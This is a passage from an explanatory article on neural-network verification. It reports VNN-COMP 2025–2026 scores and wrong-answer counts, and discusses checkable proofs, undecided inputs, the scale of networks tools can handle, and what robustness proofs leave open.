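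A verifier can also check its own calculations. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, runs the network on sample inputs and compares the neurons' values with the bounds it has computed for them. If a neuron's bounds are −2 and 2 and a sample gives 2.1, the bounds are wrong. Passing this test doesn't prove the bounds are right, since the samples may not include an input that violates them.

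### The competition in 2025 and 2026

The main public comparison of verifiers is VNN-COMP, which has run every year since 2020. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each instance. A correct proof or a valid attack earns 10 points, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one that reports an attack has to produce it. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and the others are scored in proportion.

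The penalty is large, but it doesn't require certainty. A tool gains on average by guessing whenever it is right more than

150/(150 + 10) = 93.75%

of the time. A benchmark score also cannot fall below zero, so once a tool has lost all its points on a benchmark, further errors there cost nothing.

The 2026 competition, held in Lisbon in July, had 3,373 instances in its main track. Ladner and colleagues report these totals:

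| Tool | Score | Attacks | Proofs | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 963 | 1,028 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 898 | 878 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,022 | 1,026 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,045 | 632 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |
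| ACT | 650.3 | 759 | 799 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 695 | 683 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 355 | 204 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The last column counts both false proofs and attacks reported without a valid counterexample. Agate's developer says a late bug corrupted the counterexamples the tool wrote out. Agate lost points on 46 instances of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, where 47 instances have attacks, so most of its errors were probably real attacks that it reported badly. A tool with a zero in this column may still have given false proofs, because the organisers can spot one only if another tool finds the attack or the answer is known in advance.

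Vibecheck's developers wrote the verifier in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It came a close second, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. That is impressive, but users have one more reason to want proofs they can check independently when a verifier is this new.

### What branch and bound adds

SuperSimple is a useful baseline because it has no branch and bound. It runs PGD, then computes a CROWN bound and an α-CROWN bound, and gives up if none of these settles the question. The table compares it with α,β-CROWN on five of the benchmarks.

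| Benchmark | Attacks, α,β-CROWN | Attacks, SuperSimple | Proofs, α,β-CROWN | Proofs, SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 47 | 38 | 139 | 54 |
| Control certificates (cersyve) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Certified training | 11 | 11 | 27 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33 | 33 | 127 | 0 |
| cora (images) | 127 | 126 | 25 | 21 |

On these five, SuperSimple found 96% as many attacks as α,β-CROWN but only 23% as many proofs. Over the whole track the figures are 85% and 27%, although SuperSimple took part in only 17 of the 24 benchmarks. The proof gap on CIFAR-100 is partly deliberate, since the benchmark's designers left out images that CROWN alone could prove safe. Still, on most of these problems, plain PGD already finds the attacks that exist, and the tree search mainly adds proofs.

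### When two opposite answers both score

In 2025, the competition's organisers found that some counterexamples worked on one computer and failed on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored it twice, once with no tolerance for rounding and once accepting violations within 0.000001.

| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
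| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

Each tool was credited with the same number of attacks both times. The extra errors were all claimed proofs of safety that were now contradicted by an accepted counterexample.

Under the strict scoring, tools on both sides of some of these contradictions earned points. On CIFAR-100, which has only 200 instances in the benchmark, NNV got credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 attacks, so at least 19 instances counted as both safe and attackable. NNV came first on that benchmark. Its false proofs may come from a statistical method it includes, which gives only probabilistic guarantees, though the report doesn't show where NNV used it. In 2026, NNV reported only 93 proofs on CIFAR-100.

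SobolBox benefited even more. On the sentence benchmark, it got credit for 795 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 647 attacks. The benchmark has only 1,080 instances, so at least 362 of those proofs conflict with an attack.

The 2026 rules are stricter about inputs and require a counterexample to lie exactly inside the allowed region. The organisers compute the network's output themselves with a fixed version of the software. If the output misses the violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers can't use that counterexample to penalise another tool's proof. This protects correct proofs from counterexamples that exist only because of rounding, but a false proof close to the boundary can still go unpunished.

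### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could write down its reasoning so that a much simpler program can check it. Take the two-neuron network f = 2.5 − y₁ − y₂, where y₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The search closed three regions. An attack in any of them would need y₁ + y₂ ≥ 2.5, but:

- where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, y₁ is zero and y₂ is at most 1 + 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which is at most 2;
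- where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, y₂ is zero and y₁ is at most 2;
- where both are at least zero, y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2.

Each region leads to the contradiction 2.5 ≤ 2. The checker has to confirm that the three regions cover the whole box, that each line bounds its ReLU and that the sums are right, all of which it can do with exact fractions. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the splits or found the lines, so a bug or rounding error in the search can make the check fail but cannot get a false proof accepted.

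Bound propagation is well suited to exact checking, because any α between 0 and 1 and any β ≥ 0 give a valid bound. The verifier can find good values with fast, imprecise arithmetic, and a checker can then recompute the bound exactly with the same values.

Proof size is a difficulty. The largest quadrotor proof described earlier needed almost 1.5 billion subproblems, about half of which would be closed regions. If each closed region took one kilobyte to record, the proof would take up roughly 750 gigabytes. Clipping, cuts and learned conflicts make the proof shorter, but the checker would have to verify each of them too.

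VNN-COMP does not yet require such proofs. Ladner and colleagues call it a longer-term goal and note that research on generating them is growing.

### How many inputs remain undecided

One 2026 benchmark measures how many images the best verifier fails to decide on recent networks. Its designer, Konstantin Kaulen, trained six image classifiers to be provably robust, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Any image that timed out could be safe or attackable, so the last column gives a range for the true robust accuracy.

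| Network | Correct without attack | Proved safe | Timed out | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0–72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255, wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3–74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5–36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 34.6–35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 27.8–30.2% |
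| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255, wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 28.4–32.4% |

The gap is large enough to affect decisions. Nobody can yet tell whether the first network or its wide version is more robust, because the first has clearly higher proven robustness but the wide one has a higher upper limit. The 2,994 timeouts used about 35 days of computing time without producing a verdict.

For the competition, Kaulen picked 60 of these instances, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, and Vibecheck 33.

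These networks are a favourable case because they were trained to be easy to verify. The gap tends to be wider for networks trained only against attacks. In the cutting-plane tests described earlier, the best version still left more than ten percentage points undecided on one CIFAR-10 network.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

The number of parameters (weights and constants) in a network doesn't reliably show how hard the network is to verify. The table gives the network sizes in some of the 2026 benchmarks.

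| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 |
| Image generators | up to 68 million | 5 |
| Lattice networks | up to 67 million | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | up to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Vision transformers | up to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Control certificates | up to 4,000 | up to 6 |

α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 image-generator instances but only 160 of the 200 on CIFAR-100, where the networks are much smaller. The generators have only five inputs, so the search can split on those instead of on neurons.

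Across the 18 VGG16 instances, the number of pixels that may change ranges from one to all of them. VGG16's inclusion in the benchmark list doesn't mean that any tool can prove the hardest instances. Large language models have billions of parameters, and none of the benchmarks includes one.

The transformers in the competition are tiny, with two or three layers and three attention heads. They classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and their designers replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with a simpler one. Even so, the attacker may change each pixel by only 1/255. α,β-CROWN settled at least 82 of the 200 transformer instances, since it left 209 instances unsettled in the whole track and at least 91 of those were in other benchmarks.

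Transformers are harder to verify because they contain more than ReLUs. Attention multiplies pairs of values that both depend on the input. If u and v each lie between −1 and 1, the best linear lower bounds on their product are

uv ≥ u + v − 1 and uv ≥ −u − v − 1.

At u = v = 0 the product is 0, but both bounds give −1. Halving the range of u shrinks this error, but no finite number of such splits makes the product linear. The argument that guarantees an answer after 2^N activation patterns therefore no longer applies, because it depends on each ReLU becoming exactly linear once its state is fixed.

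Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in difficulty. The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites existing networks so that stable neurons become unstable. Suppose a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3, so that its ReLU is always on. We can replace its output with

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

which always equals z. The network has exactly the same adversarial examples as before, but the verifier now has two unstable neurons to deal with instead of none.

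### What a proof leaves open

A typical robustness proof covers one image and one perturbation set. It doesn't cover other images, slightly larger changes, or a rotation that changes every pixel by more than ε. If 60% of a test set is proven safe, that percentage is a good estimate of the share of similar images that are safe, but an attacker who can choose the image will start from one that hasn't been proven safe.

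A system could run the verifier on every image it receives. If the verifier proves that all points within ε of the received image get the same answer, an attacker who changed the original by at most ε hasn't changed the answer, because the original is one of those points. This defence fails against larger changes, and it needs a proof for every image, which may take minutes.

Verification researchers have responded mainly by proving broader properties. The control certificates in the table, for example, cover every state in a bounded range. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled all 12 of those instances, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. The proofs assume an accurate model of the physical system. In the related quadrotor benchmark, that model is a small neural network trained to approximate the real dynamics.

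Other benchmarks replace the box of pixel changes with more realistic changes. MetaRoom covers the images that a camera could record as it moves, though the movement can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark uses a generative network to produce sheared digits, so its proofs cover only the distortions the network can generate.

In the sentence benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the result. The verifier checks a box around the numbers for one sentence and a set of automatically generated rewordings. The proof covers the small network but not the language model, and a new paraphrase can fall outside the box.

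A new version of the competition's specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, also lets a property refer to several runs of a network or to several networks. A verifier can then compare two runs to check, for example, that raising a certain input never lowers the output anywhere in a range. Ladner and colleagues report that all the main-track benchmarks are already available in this language, and they hope it will encourage harder and more complex problems next year.
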